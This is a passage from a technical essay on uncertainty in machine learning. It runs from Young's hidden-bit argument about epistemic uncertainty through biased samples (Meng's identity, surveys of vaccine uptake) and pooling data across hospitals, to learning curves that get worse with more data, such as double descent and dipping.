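When $n\eta(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ is at most 1/2, the bracket raised to the power $n$ is at least 1/2, so at least a quarter of the original term remains. If one example in 1,000 is relevant, $\eta(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ is 0.00064, and the guarantee holds for up to 781 examples.

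The guarantee is conservative. A set of 781 examples has a 46% chance of containing no relevant example, in which case the epistemic term stays the same. Averaged over the number of relevant examples, the epistemic term is about 0.234 nats, nearly two-thirds of its original value.

More data do eventually shrink the term. After 10,000 examples, about ten of them relevant, Young's upper bound puts it below 0.02 nats. So the textbook definition is strictly false only when the overlap is zero, as Young acknowledges. But with any realistic amount of data, a source with very little overlap behaves much like one with none, and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $1/\eta$. Matching the 400-patient trial with hospital records in which one treatment in 1,000 was decided by accident would take 400,000 records, and the analyst would have to know which 400 were the accidents.

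### When new data raise the epistemic term

In the hidden-bit example, uninformative data leave the epistemic term flat. In other problems they push it up. Young derives an identity for the value of any new observation $Z$, averaged over the possible data:

$$\text{fall in the epistemic term} = I(J;Z\mid D_n) - I(J;Z\mid Y_\star,D_n).$$

The information that $Z$ and $Y_\star$ together carry about $J$ equals what $Y_\star$ carries alone plus what $Z$ adds. It also equals what $Z$ carries alone plus what $Y_\star$ adds. Setting the two sums equal and rearranging proves the identity.

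On average, an observation reduces the epistemic term by the information it gives about $J$, minus the information it would give about $J$ to someone who already knew the target. If the training source cannot distinguish the possible values of $J$, the first amount is zero. The second is never negative, so the epistemic term stays level or rises on average.

The information an observation carries about a target can rise once another variable is known. For example, a staircase lamp is lit when exactly one of its two switches is up, and each switch is up or down with equal probability. Let $J$ be the position of the upstairs switch, let the target be the position of the downstairs switch, and let the new observation be whether the lamp is lit. The observation alone carries no information about the target, but together with $J$ it determines the target.

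| Bits | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the lamp | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After seeing the lamp | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Before anyone looks at the lamp, knowing the position of the upstairs switch would not help to predict the position of the downstairs one. Once someone has seen the lamp, knowing the upstairs position would be enough to work out the downstairs one. Seeing the lamp therefore turns one bit of aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty.

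This is consistent with Good's theorem that evidence never raises expected entropy. The theorem applies to the total entropy, which has stayed at 1 bit. It does not limit how that total divides into epistemic and aleatoric parts, so the epistemic part can grow as long as the aleatoric part shrinks by at least as much on average.

Young also measured a rise in the epistemic term in a less artificial setting, predicting a smooth unknown curve from noisy points. Two hypotheses describe the curve identically between −3 and 3, where all the training points lie, but under one of them it swings more widely outside that range. For a prediction at 4, the epistemic term rose with every increase in sample size, from 0.0115 nats with 2 points to 0.0145 with 32. At 8, farther from the data, it stayed at 0.1155 nats within measurement precision.

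Young concludes that spending a budget on more of the same data is worth at most zero in such cases, which is right for the uncertainty about $J$ but too strong for the prediction. In this calculation, $J$ covers only which hypothesis is true, and everything else unknown about the curve counts as "aleatoric", although it isn't chance. Points near 3 reveal something about the curve at 4, so the total uncertainty falls and the predictions improve. If $J$ covered the whole curve, the aleatoric part would be just the constant measurement noise, and the epistemic part would fall along with the total. In the hidden-bit example, however, the extra data improve nothing.

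### A test that can only say yes

Since the epistemic term cannot fall when the data carry no information about $J$, a fall shows that they carry some. Young turns this into a statistical test:

1. Simulate many training sets of a small size and many of a larger size.
2. Compute the epistemic term for each.
3. If the average for the larger size is lower by more than a set threshold, reject the hypothesis that the source is uninformative.

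The threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which also gave the error bounds for a finite class of formulas. It is 0.021 nats for two hypotheses, 8,000 training sets of each size and a 5% limit on false alarms. Young compared training sets of 2 and 24 points. When the points could distinguish the two hypotheses, the term fell by about 0.036 nats, and the test detected the drop in all ten runs. When the hypotheses differed only outside the training range, the test raised no false alarms in ten runs.

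A failure to reject is weak evidence that the data carry no information, because useful data may reduce uncertainty slowly. With one relevant example in 1,000 and label noise of 0.1, the epistemic term falls by only about 0.005 nats between 2 and 24 examples, well under the threshold. The term can also rise before it falls. For one pair of curve hypotheses that enough data could separate, it rose until there were about 12 points and then fell.

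The test also requires computing the epistemic term, which is possible when the competing hypotheses are known in advance, as they are for networks trained on simulated problems. Ordinary trained networks have no such known set of hypotheses. Young shows that ensemble disagreement can shrink to almost nothing while the true epistemic term stays the same, so disagreement is not a reliable substitute for that term. Whether weaker evidence would be enough for ordinary networks is an open question.

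### The dispute over the two words

Young's theorem is relevant to the debate over whether researchers should keep the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic". In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues argue for replacing them, because researchers need to distinguish at least four ideas: how uncertain a model is, how far more data would reduce that uncertainty, how well the model predicts, and how much the outcomes themselves vary. Two terms are too few for this, and the paper shows that researchers have used each one for several different mathematical quantities.

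In place of the old split they put a calculation that starts from three choices: a loss function, a learning method and a *policy* for acquiring data. Write $h_n$ for the model's present uncertainty and $h_\infty$ for its uncertainty after unlimited further data collected under policy $\pi$. Then

$$\underbrace{h_n-\mathbb{E}_\pi[h_\infty]}_{\text{reducible}} \quad\text{and}\quad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi[h_\infty]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

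add up to the total. For the hidden bit, a policy of sampling only at $X=0$ makes the whole bit irreducible, and a policy that includes $X=1$ makes it all reducible. Bickford Smith and colleagues note that the choice of policy should stop mattering if the model is well specified, the updating is exact and the policy samples densely across all inputs. Young's training data break the last of these conditions.

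Since nobody has unlimited data, one recommendation is to estimate the expected reduction in uncertainty or error from a batch of realistic size. This estimate usually relies on the model's own prediction of what the new data would look like, which can be wrong if the model is poor.

*The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning*, a 2026 paper by Yusuf Sale, Nikita Kotelevskii and two colleagues, defends the distinction against its critics. It argues that the distinction is relative to a modelling setup, so the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one setup and epistemic in another. Alamri and colleagues quote its argument that the critics have found "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks" and not a flaw in the distinction.

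*What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (Sale, Bülte and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pendulum whose exact starting angle is unknown. If the pendulum started once, at a definite angle that someone measured badly, the uncertainty is epistemic, and a better sensor would reduce it. If a person releases it by hand repeatedly, slightly differently each time, and the task is to predict the next swing, the uncertainty is aleatoric.

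Sale and colleagues also describe the physical counterpart of Young's problem. A sensor may record only part of a system's state, and some differences in the rest may never affect its readings. For instance, a speedometer cannot show where on a straight track a train started, however long it runs. They call this uncertainty epistemic and say it persists "regardless of measurement effort". But their introduction describes epistemic uncertainty as reducible in principle by gathering more information. These statements are consistent only if "more information" can include readings from a different sensor.

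Young anticipates the defence that "reducible" means reducible by *some* data, and replies that anyone who makes it gives up the textbook definition and accepts that reducibility depends on the acquisition class. If every conceivable observation is allowed, the contradiction disappears, but "reducible" no longer indicates whether the data one can actually collect will help.

Young adds that researchers' tools are often based on the narrow definition, whatever definition the researchers themselves state. Some researchers validate a measure of epistemic uncertainty by showing that it shrinks as the training set grows, but a correct measure would fail this test in the hidden-bit example. At least one widely used method builds the shrinkage into its formula.

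Young also criticizes systems that respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data, but this criticism applies only to some of them. In *active learning*, a system chooses which cases a person should label next. If it can request a label at $X=1$, it will learn the hidden bit immediately, so it is right to collect data where the epistemic score is high. The criticism applies when the system can draw only from the old source, or when the needed label does not exist, such as whether an untreated patient would have recovered on the drug.

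The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. For Bickford Smith and colleagues, reducibility depends on a policy; for Sale and colleagues, on a modelling setup; and for Young, on an acquisition class. All three would require an analyst to say what may change before calling any uncertainty reducible. A wider definition of epistemic uncertainty also avoids Young's contradiction. Under the one in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), for example, more data, better modelling or better theory can reduce epistemic uncertainty.

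The old terms for uncertainty are adequate in a paper that states its setup, but they are risky in a system that reports a single epistemic number. As Young points out, people cannot tell from that number whether to collect more data or different data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that the source of the uncertainty might not matter to someone who must decide immediately, but it does matter to someone who can postpone the decision and gather information.

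### Uncertain weights and a known function

Data can also leave something undetermined without any harm to predictions. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, studies networks with more units than they need. A unit of the kind Rügamer considers multiplies its input by one weight, replaces any negative result with zero and multiplies the outcome by another weight. Suppose the true function is $\max(x,0)$. One unit with both weights equal to 1 computes it exactly. So do two units, one with both weights equal to 0.6 and the other with both equal to 0.8, because

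$$0.6\max(0.6x,0)+0.8\max(0.8x,0)=(0.36+0.64)\max(x,0)=\max(x,0).$$

Any other pair of shares that adds up to 1 would work equally well. All such pairs give the same prediction for every input, so no training example can distinguish between them. The usual prior, which favours small weights, cannot distinguish between them either, because the sum of the squared weights is always 2. Swapping the two units also changes the weights without changing the function.

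When many settings of the weights make identical predictions, the posterior remains spread over them even with unlimited data. The mutual information between weights and outcome, the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, is then zero, although the weights are still unknown.

Rügamer checked this on simulated data from a network with five hidden units, using 64 to 16,384 training examples. When the fitted network also had five units, its predictions converged on the true function as examples were added. The variance of its weights within a single arrangement vanished, but the variance across equivalent arrangements did not shrink. Wider networks split the true units' contributions among their spare units in the proportions the theory predicted. The exact results cover only networks with one hidden layer, but Rügamer expects similar arguments to apply to many larger ones.

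Young calls the setting of Rügamer's networks a dual of the hidden bit. The lasting uncertainty in these networks is about the weights and does not affect the prediction, whereas the hidden bit is what the model has to predict. Someone who looked only at the weights could spend money on data that would not improve the predictions.

The leftover uncertainty does affect procedures that work on the weights directly. Some methods for training a network on successive tasks protect the weights that seemed important for earlier ones. Rügamer found that variance from interchangeable weights distorted these estimates of importance and kept the network from changing enough. Correcting for that variance, with no additional data, helped the network adapt to new tasks.

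## Biased samples and data added from other sources

Training data can be relevant to the question but come from an unrepresentative mix of cases. The simplest model, which predicts the population's average grade for every pupil, shows the effect most clearly. With a random sample, the estimated average typically differs from the true average by $\sigma/\sqrt n$. If pupils choose whether to take part, that formula no longer describes the error.

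### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of a sample average, whatever process produced the sample. Let $G$ be the outcome, and let $R$ be 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else. If $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the whole population, the sample average is $\mathbb{E}[RG]/\mathbb{E}[R]$. Its error is therefore

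$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[RG]}{\mathbb{E}[R]}-\mathbb{E}[G]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R,G)}{\mathbb{E}[R]}.$$

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. If the sample contains a fraction $f$ of the population, $R$ has an average of $f$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Substituting these gives

$$\text{error}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome and $\rho$ is the correlation between being in the sample and the outcome. The identity assumes only that the recorded outcomes are correct.

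Suppose 5,000 of a city's 20,000 pupils report their grades, and pupils with better grades are slightly more likely to reply, so that $\rho=0.1$. With $\sigma=15$, the sample average is too high by $0.1\times\sqrt3\times15=2.6$ points, although the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.21. A random sample of 33 pupils would typically do as well. In general, the *effective sample size*, meaning the size of a random sample with the same expected squared error, is about

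$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{1}{\rho^2}.$$

Much smaller correlations matter in a national poll. If 2 million of 200 million people respond, $f$ is 1%, and a correlation of 0.005 makes their responses only as accurate as $\frac{1}{99}\times40{,}000$, or about 400, random ones. Meng found a negative correlation of about this size for support for Donald Trump in a large survey before the 2016 US election. In an evenly divided electorate, a correlation of this size would arise if 0.95% of one candidate's supporters responded and 1.05% of the other's. The first candidate's estimated support would then be 47.5% instead of 50%, with a nominal 95% interval of only 0.07 points either way.

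Random sampling works so well because it keeps $\rho$ to about $1/\sqrt N$ in a population of $N$ people, which is 0.00007 for 200 million. A correlation of 0.005 is 70 times as large, so the poll's error is 70 times its own standard error.

The effect of adding responses depends on how $\rho$ changes. If it stayed at 0.005, responses from half the population would give an estimate as accurate as one from 40,000 random responses. But suppose the pollsters just invite ten times as many people, and 9.5% of one camp and 10.5% of the other respond. The sample still shows 47.5%, and because $\rho$ has risen to 0.017, the estimate from 20 million responses is still only as accurate as one from 400 random responses.

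Calculating $\rho$ requires an outside benchmark, such as the election result, because everyone in the sample has $R=1$. Very high coverage can still make up for some selection bias. Meng compares a 1% random survey with a 60% response rate to an administrative dataset covering 80% of the population. The administrative data give the more accurate average unless their $\rho$ is more than about 26 times the survey's. At 50% coverage, the threshold falls to about 13 times.

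A biased average does less harm to predictions for individuals. The 2.6-point error adds 6.75 to the squared error of 225 that the school model would have without it. More replies from the same kinds of pupils would not remove the bias.

### Three surveys of vaccination

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counts of US adults who had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose.

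| | Axios–Ipsos | Census Household Pulse | Delphi–Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 1,000 per wave | 75,000 per wave | 250,000 per week |
| Recruitment | panel recruited by post | text message and email | notice on Facebook |
| Overestimate in May 2021 | 4 points | 14 points | 17 points |

Delphi–Facebook's effective sample size was below 10 in April. By May, the Household Pulse's effective sample size was less than 1% of its nominal size, or fewer than 750 responses.

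A conventional confidence interval accounts for random variation in who a survey reaches, which averages out as responses accumulate, but not for systematic differences between people who answer and people who don't. Delphi–Facebook's intervals therefore extended only about a quarter of a percentage point either way, though its estimates were off by up to 17 points. Axios–Ipsos's intervals extended roughly three points either way and contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves.

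Part of the bias came from who used Facebook and who answered the survey. Adults with no education beyond high school made up 39% of the population but only 21% of Delphi–Facebook's sample, even after its organisers weighted the responses by age, gender and state. The Household Pulse did weight by education and race, but its estimate was still more than ten points too high. Andridge (2023), in *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias*, suspects that people opposed to vaccines were less willing to answer a survey about the pandemic. Only about 7% of the people sampled for the Household Pulse responded, so they could easily have differed from the rest in this way.

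To check how much the weighting mattered, Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave using only age and gender. Its overestimate rose from one point to two, while Delphi–Facebook's at that time was 11. Most of the difference must therefore have come from recruitment. Ipsos had drawn its panel from a list of postal addresses and given tablets to members without internet access. Two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys also missed the CDC figure, so a smaller sample did not in itself prevent error.

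Delphi–Facebook's designers objected that the survey was meant to track trends and compare places. A sample of 10 people could not rank the 50 states by vaccination rate at all. *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021) estimated that a random sample would need nearly 4,000 people to match the accuracy of their survey's ranking on the date for which critics had tested it, and over 70,000 in some other weeks.

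Their calculation shows that an effective sample size applies to one question, not to a whole dataset, as Meng also says. This is a better defense of the survey's rankings than of its trends. A constant bias would cancel in a comparison of two dates, but this one grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey exaggerated the speed of vaccination.

### When reweighting works

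The organisers of a survey can correct for uneven response rates if they have measured whatever makes some people more likely to respond. Suppose half of the city's 20,000 pupils have a parent with a degree. Their average grade is 60, and the other pupils' average is 50, so the true average is 55. If 30% of the first group reply and 10% of the second, the 4,000 replies average 57.5. Counting each reply from the second group three times brings the average back to 55. This weighting reduces precision, because the 1,000 replies from the second group now carry half the weight, and the result is only as precise as one from 3,000 equally weighted replies.

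The correction assumes that, within each group, replying is unrelated to grades. If stronger pupils reply more often in both groups, some error remains, and it cannot be detected from the replies alone. Meng adds that weights are usually estimates and, in a large population, are rarely accurate enough to reduce $\rho$ to its level under random sampling.

Andridge shows what analysts can do when they suspect an unmeasured cause:

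1. Among respondents, predict vaccination from characteristics such as age and education.
2. Compare respondents' average predicted value with the one implied by census figures for the population.
3. Use that gap to estimate how far non-respondents differ in vaccination itself, under a range of assumptions about why people respond.

The range runs from responding that depends only on the measured characteristics to responding that depends on vaccination itself. The correction is larger at the second end, by a factor of four if the characteristics have a correlation of 0.5 with the tendency to be vaccinated. For the two big surveys, the method would have shown the direction of the bias and put useful bounds on it, but would not have given its exact size.

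A model trained on a biased sample can sometimes predict well even if the examples aren't reweighted. Take the curve $y=x^2$ again, and suppose every training example has $x$ between 0 and 1, while the model will face values from −1 to 1. Given enough points, fitting a quadratic recovers the right coefficients and predicts well everywhere. But the straight line that best fits the training range, $x-\frac16$, has an average squared distance from the curve of 0.67 over the full range, about seven and a half times that of the best line for the full range. If the sample contained some negative values, giving them more weight would bring the fitted line close to that best line. If it contained none, only the assumption that the curve is quadratic would justify predictions for negative $x$.

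### The trade in pooling sources

When one source is too small, the obvious remedy is to add others. Suppose the authority wants the average grade in a group of villages. It has $n$ village pupils, and could add $m$ city pupils whose true average differs by $d$ points. Pooling them all gives an expected squared error of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n+m}+\left(\frac{m}{n+m}\,d\right)^2.$$

More pupils shrink the first term, but a larger share of city pupils increases the second. With $\sigma=15$ and 900 city pupils available:

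| Village pupils | Village only | Pooled, $d=1$ | Pooled, $d=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.25 | 1.04 | 3.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 1.02 |

Setting the pooled error against $\sigma^2/n$ shows that pooling helps exactly when

$$d^2<\sigma^2\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right).$$

With unlimited city pupils, the condition becomes $d<\sigma/\sqrt n$. The difference between the city and the village must be smaller than the standard error of the village sample alone, which is 1.5 points for 100 pupils and 0.5 for 1,000. The same city data can therefore help when the village sample is small but do harm once it is large enough.

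*CTRL Your Shift* (2025) extends this analysis to trained models. In its simplified setting, the excess error grows with the model's complexity, the noise in the outcome, the strength of the shift and the share of data from shifted sources.

### Intensive-care records from 12 hospitals

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) tested this trade-off on US intensive-care records in *The Data Addition Dilemma*. They set aside 1,500 patient stays for training and 400 for testing from each of the 12 largest hospitals in a public database. They trained models to predict whether a patient would die, using the first 24 hours of data. They scored the models by *AUC*, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

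Doubling the training set with a second hospital's records helped or hurt depending on where the model would be used. With logistic regression, adding records from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01.

To choose sources without training a model on every combination, Shen and colleagues proposed a rule:

1. Train a classifier to tell the candidate hospital's records from those of the hospital where the model will be used.
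2. Average the probability it gives the candidate's records of being the candidate's. A value near 0.5 means the two sets look alike, and a value near 1 means they are easy to tell apart.
3. Add the hospitals with the lowest averages.

At hospital 199, logistic regression scored 0.842 when trained on the hospital's own data. Adding data from the three closest hospitals raised the score to 0.855, and adding data from the three furthest lowered it to 0.826. Adding a mixture of data from all the other hospitals left it at 0.842.

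The rule is a sensible screen, but the evidence for it is limited. Its distance score had a correlation of only −0.30 with how well a model trained at one hospital worked at another, and the step-by-step additions covered two hospitals. At typical death rates of 5 to 10%, 400 test stays contain 20 to 40 deaths, so differences of one or two hundredths are small even after averaging over repeated runs. One neural network improved slightly at hospital 443 even when data from the three furthest hospitals were added. Differences in patients' age, race and sex did not reliably predict which sources would transfer well, so similar demographics are a poor basis for choosing a partner hospital.

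### Later studies of medical data

The shift between hospitals is often large. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* reports that models predicting death lost 6 to 12 points of AUC, on a 100-point scale, when moved from one hospital dataset to another.

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, studied how the value of outside data changes as local data accumulate, using nine databases with 400,000 patients from three continents. With very few local patients, using a model trained elsewhere without changes worked best. With more, adjusting that model to the local data worked best, for example by keeping the structure of its decision trees and re-estimating their predictions. With many, a model trained only on local patients worked best.

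They put the value of the outside data at roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and found that it disappeared once a hospital had 10,000 to 50,000 of its own. The value could also be far lower. At a Chinese children's hospital, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients to predict creatinine, a marker of kidney function, matched the models trained only on outside data. On these figures, most of the hospitals that Shen and colleagues studied, with 1,500 training stays each, should have been able to benefit from outside data used carefully. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) supports this, reporting that a network pre-trained on pooled records and then adjusted to a new dataset beat models trained from scratch, particularly when the new dataset had fewer than 5,000 examples.

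Careless pooling can do much more harm than the hospital experiments suggest. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) began with 5,997 breast-screening exams from Newfoundland and Labrador, of which only 149 were suspicious. To supply more positive examples, they added abnormal cases from a Chinese collection and from a collection of digitised American film mammograms. The AUC on Newfoundland patients fell from 0.737 to 0.644 or less, and was lowest, at 0.620, with both collections added.

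All the normal exams still came from Newfoundland, so during training any sign that an image came from elsewhere marked it as abnormal. A second classifier using the same image features identified each exam's source almost perfectly, even though all the images had been processed the same way. Learning to recognise the source does not help a model on a test set from Newfoundland alone. The result is strong evidence against adding a source that supplies only one of the two classes, and weaker evidence against pooling complete datasets.

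### Mixing text for language models

Developers of language models face the pooling problem on a larger scale, because their training text comes from many sources, such as books, Wikipedia and computer code. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) defines the task as choosing each source's share to minimise the loss on a target mix of text, for a fixed model size and a fixed total of training tokens. Because the total is fixed, adding text from one source, even good text, means using less from the others.

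Trying many mixtures at full size would be too expensive, so developers train small models on different mixtures, fit a formula to their losses and extrapolate. However, *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which none of the methods tested consistently beat sampling all sources uniformly. Chen and colleagues attributed this to formulas that leave out interactions, such as one source becoming more useful when another is present.

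*Repetition Mismatch* (2026) identifies another reason why small experiments mislead. If a source has 1 billion tokens and makes up 10% of the training mix, a trial run of 10 billion tokens uses each of the source's tokens once, but a full run of 1 trillion uses each one 100 times. The full run therefore gets far less new information per token from that source.

Repetition matters most when the text a developer cares about is scarce, as with a language that has few written sources. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that repeating scarce target text brought diminishing returns, and that larger models extracted more from it. Its fitted law uses the amount of target text and the computing budget to estimate the best share of target text in the training mixture. In experiments covering several languages and subject areas, the law predicted the best mixture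 more accurately than formulas that ignored either repetition or the differences between sources.

### Varied sources and new populations

A model's owner may care more about places that have supplied no data yet than about the original population. Suppose the average grade is 55 in the city and 51 in the villages, and the authority has unlimited data from both. Predicting 53 everywhere, the average of the two, instead of 55 adds 4 to the squared error in the city. In a new town with an average of 52, it cuts the squared error from bias from 9 to 1, but in a town with an average of 56, it raises that error from 1 to 9. Adding data from varied sources therefore helps in new places only if they resemble the mixture more than they resemble the original source.

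Londschien and colleagues used the differences between hospitals more deliberately. Their method, *anchor regression*, penalises a model whose average error varies from one training hospital to another. The model loses some accuracy on the training hospitals but relies more on relationships that hold across all of them. At its best setting, the method cut squared error by about 1% at several new hospitals and by about 3% at the children's hospital. For some hospitals, matching the improved model would have taken data from about twice as many local patients as matching the ordinary one. However, the best setting is hard to find without data from the new hospital, and the usual selection method chose too weak a penalty for the most unusual hospitals.

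Simply combining sources gives less consistent results. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) describes networks trained on two collections of eye images and tested on a third. Their average AUC was 0.695, which was 0.034 higher than that of networks trained only on the worse collection but 0.048 lower than that of networks trained only on the better one. In *From zero-target transfer to target-site personalization* (2026), models that detect falls on video transferred to several kinds of recordings absent from their training data, but the best mixture of training sources depended on the test recordings.

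## When a larger training set gives worse predictions

Adding data from city pupils can worsen predictions for villages because the pupils come from a different population. Some learning algorithms also get worse with more data even when each new example is freshly drawn from the population on which the model will be used. A single unlucky example can always do harm, so the relevant measure is the expected learning curve, which shows the prediction error at each training-set size, averaged over all the training sets one might have drawn. In *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, Loog and Viering (2022) cite textbooks and papers in which this curve is expected to fall, then list the known ways it can rise.

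### The spike where examples equal variables

Suppose an outcome is the sum of two inputs, so both true weights are 1, and each recorded outcome may be slightly off. A learner fits the two weights by least squares. If several pairs of weights fit equally well, it takes the pair with the smallest sum of squares. Three examples arrive one at a time:

| New example (inputs) | True outcome | Recorded outcome | Fitted weights | Extra squared error |
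|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.10 and 0 | 1.01 |
| 1 and 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.10 and −1.00 | 4.01 |
| 0 and 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 and 0.99 | 0.0001 |

The last column gives the error above the noise floor for new cases whose inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Adding the second example quadruples this error. That example nearly repeats the first, so the learner can estimate the second weight only from the difference of 0.1 in the second input. The recording errors in the two outcomes differ by 0.2, and dividing by 0.1 gives an error of 2 in the weight. The third example measures the second weight directly, which brings the error back down.

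Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, works out the general case. There are $d$ independent, normally distributed inputs with variance 1, the true weights have a sum of squares $S$, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. For large $d$, the expected error above the noise floor is approximately

$$S\left(1-\frac nd\right)+\sigma^2\frac{n}{d-n}\quad (n<d), \qquad\qquad \sigma^2\frac{d}{n-d}\quad (n>d).$$

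The term with $S$ is the part of the pattern that $n$ examples have not yet revealed, and it shrinks steadily. The terms with $\sigma^2$ come from noise in the training outcomes, which makes the fitted weights vary from one training set to the next. They grow without limit as $n$ approaches $d$ from either side. With $d=1{,}000$, $S=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.01$, the total error, including the floor of 0.01, is:

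| Examples | Plain least squares | With the best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 500 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 900 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 990 | 1.01 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | unbounded | 0.11 |
| 1,010 | 1.01 | 0.10 |
| 1,100 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Ninety more examples take plain least squares from its best result so far back to the error of a model that has seen no data at all. (The last column belongs to the remedy described below.)

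With far fewer examples than variables, many sets of weights reproduce the training outcomes exactly, and some of those sets contain only small weights. As $n$ approaches $d$, each new example is mostly a combination of earlier ones. Only a small part of it points in a new direction, like the 0.1 in the small example, and the learner has to divide by that part. When $n=d$, only one set of weights reproduces the outcomes, including their noise, and those weights are usually very large. When $n$ exceeds $d$, no set of weights can match all the noise, so the noise begins to average out.

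The spike in error is larger when the outcomes are noisier. The school authority's long questionnaire had 240 questions and a noise floor of 170. With 250 pupils, the formula for that questionnaire gives an expected squared error of $170\times249/9$, or about 4,700, compared with 225 for predicting the average grade for everybody.

Researchers call this pattern *peaking* or *sample-wise double descent*, because the error falls, rises and falls again. It first appeared in 1989, in a linear classifier fitted by least squares. It can occur even when the model class contains the truth, as it does here. The error can also peak more than once. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) simulated data with 30 inputs, half of them with ten times the variance of the others, and found one peak at about 15 examples and another at 30. *Provable More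 Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) derives the distribution of the error as well as its average, so one can compare confidence intervals at two sample sizes and confirm that the larger sample gives a larger error.

### Tuned regularisation removes the peak

*Regularisation* means discouraging a learner from extreme solutions. *Ridge regression*, the standard version for least squares, picks the weights that minimise

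$$\text{sum of squared errors on the sample} + \lambda\times\text{sum of squared weights}.$$

In the example with two inputs, a penalty of $\lambda=0.01$ changes the weights after two examples from 1.10 and −1.00 to 1.06 and −0.30, which reduces the extra error from 4.01 to 1.69. The unlucky pair of examples still does some harm, but the penalty keeps the learner from using a large weight to fit them exactly.

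Nakkiran and colleagues proved that in the setting of the formulas above, the expected error of ridge regression never rises with more examples if $\lambda$ has its best value,

$$\lambda = \frac{d\,\sigma^2}{S}.$$

The result holds for any true weights and any number of variables, and also for penalties larger than the best one. For the 1,000 variables in the table, the best $\lambda$ is 10. The last column shows the error with this penalty, which falls steadily as the training set grows. Near the spike, at 990 examples, the penalty cuts the error from 1.01 to 0.11. Without a penalty, it would take another 110 examples to reach the same error.

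The proof applies only to inputs of equal variance. For unequal variances, Nakkiran and colleagues found the same steady decline in error in simulations, and they conjecture that it holds generally. They also found it outside simple regression, in a classifier that used 500 random features to label clothing photographs. Weakly penalised versions of the classifier got worse over part of the range of training-set sizes, but the best-penalised version did not.

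They also give a case in which more data increases the error even with the best penalty. In 98% of cases, only the first input is active and the outcome is always 1. In the other 2%, only the second is active and the outcome is +20 or −20 at random. The expected error in excess of the noise floor is at most 0.157 with one training example and at least 0.179 with two. The second example roughly doubles the chance that the sample contains a ±20 outcome. Ridge regression must apply the same penalty to both weights, although the first needs almost none and the second needs a large one.

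According to *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), the results of penalised classifiers of this type depend heavily on tuning $\lambda$ well. With a weak default penalty, a learner's error can still rise to a peak as the training set grows.

### Dipping

A peak is temporary. In *dipping*, the error reaches its lowest point at some finite number of examples, then rises and never recovers, even with unlimited data. Loog and Duin (2012), in *The Dipping Phenomenon*, introduced the term, along with a problem with one input and two classes on which many standard linear classifiers dip. Here is a version of their construction with round numbers. Cases fall at four positions, all equally common:

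| Position | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | B | A | B | A |

The learner codes A as +1 and B as −1, fits a straight line by least squares, and predicts A wherever the line is above zero. The best possible boundary, at either −2 or 2, misclassifies one position in four.

With one training example from each class, there are four equally likely samples. Two put the boundary at −2 or 2, for an error rate of 25%, and two put it at 0, for an error rate of 50%. The average error rate is 37.5%. It rises to about 44% with two examples from each class and about 49% with ten. With unlimited data, the fitted line is $x/5$, which crosses zero at 0. It classifies the outer positions correctly and the inner ones wrongly, so its error rate is 50%, the same as random guessing.

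The learner minimises squared error, which falls from an average of 6.2 with one example per class to 0.8 with unlimited data. But the line it fits with unlimited data is a poor classifier. Small samples give better classifiers only because random variation in the sample sometimes moves the boundary to a better place, and more data remove that variation.

According to Loog and Viering, dipping requires a misspecified model and a learner that optimises something other than the measure used to judge it. The second condition is very common because the error rate is hard to minimise directly, so most classifiers minimise a smoother substitute. A richer model removes the misspecification. In this example, a cubic curve can pass through all four points, and it makes no mistakes once the sample contains every position. In general, a learner that approaches the best possible predictor as data accumulate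 cannot dip.

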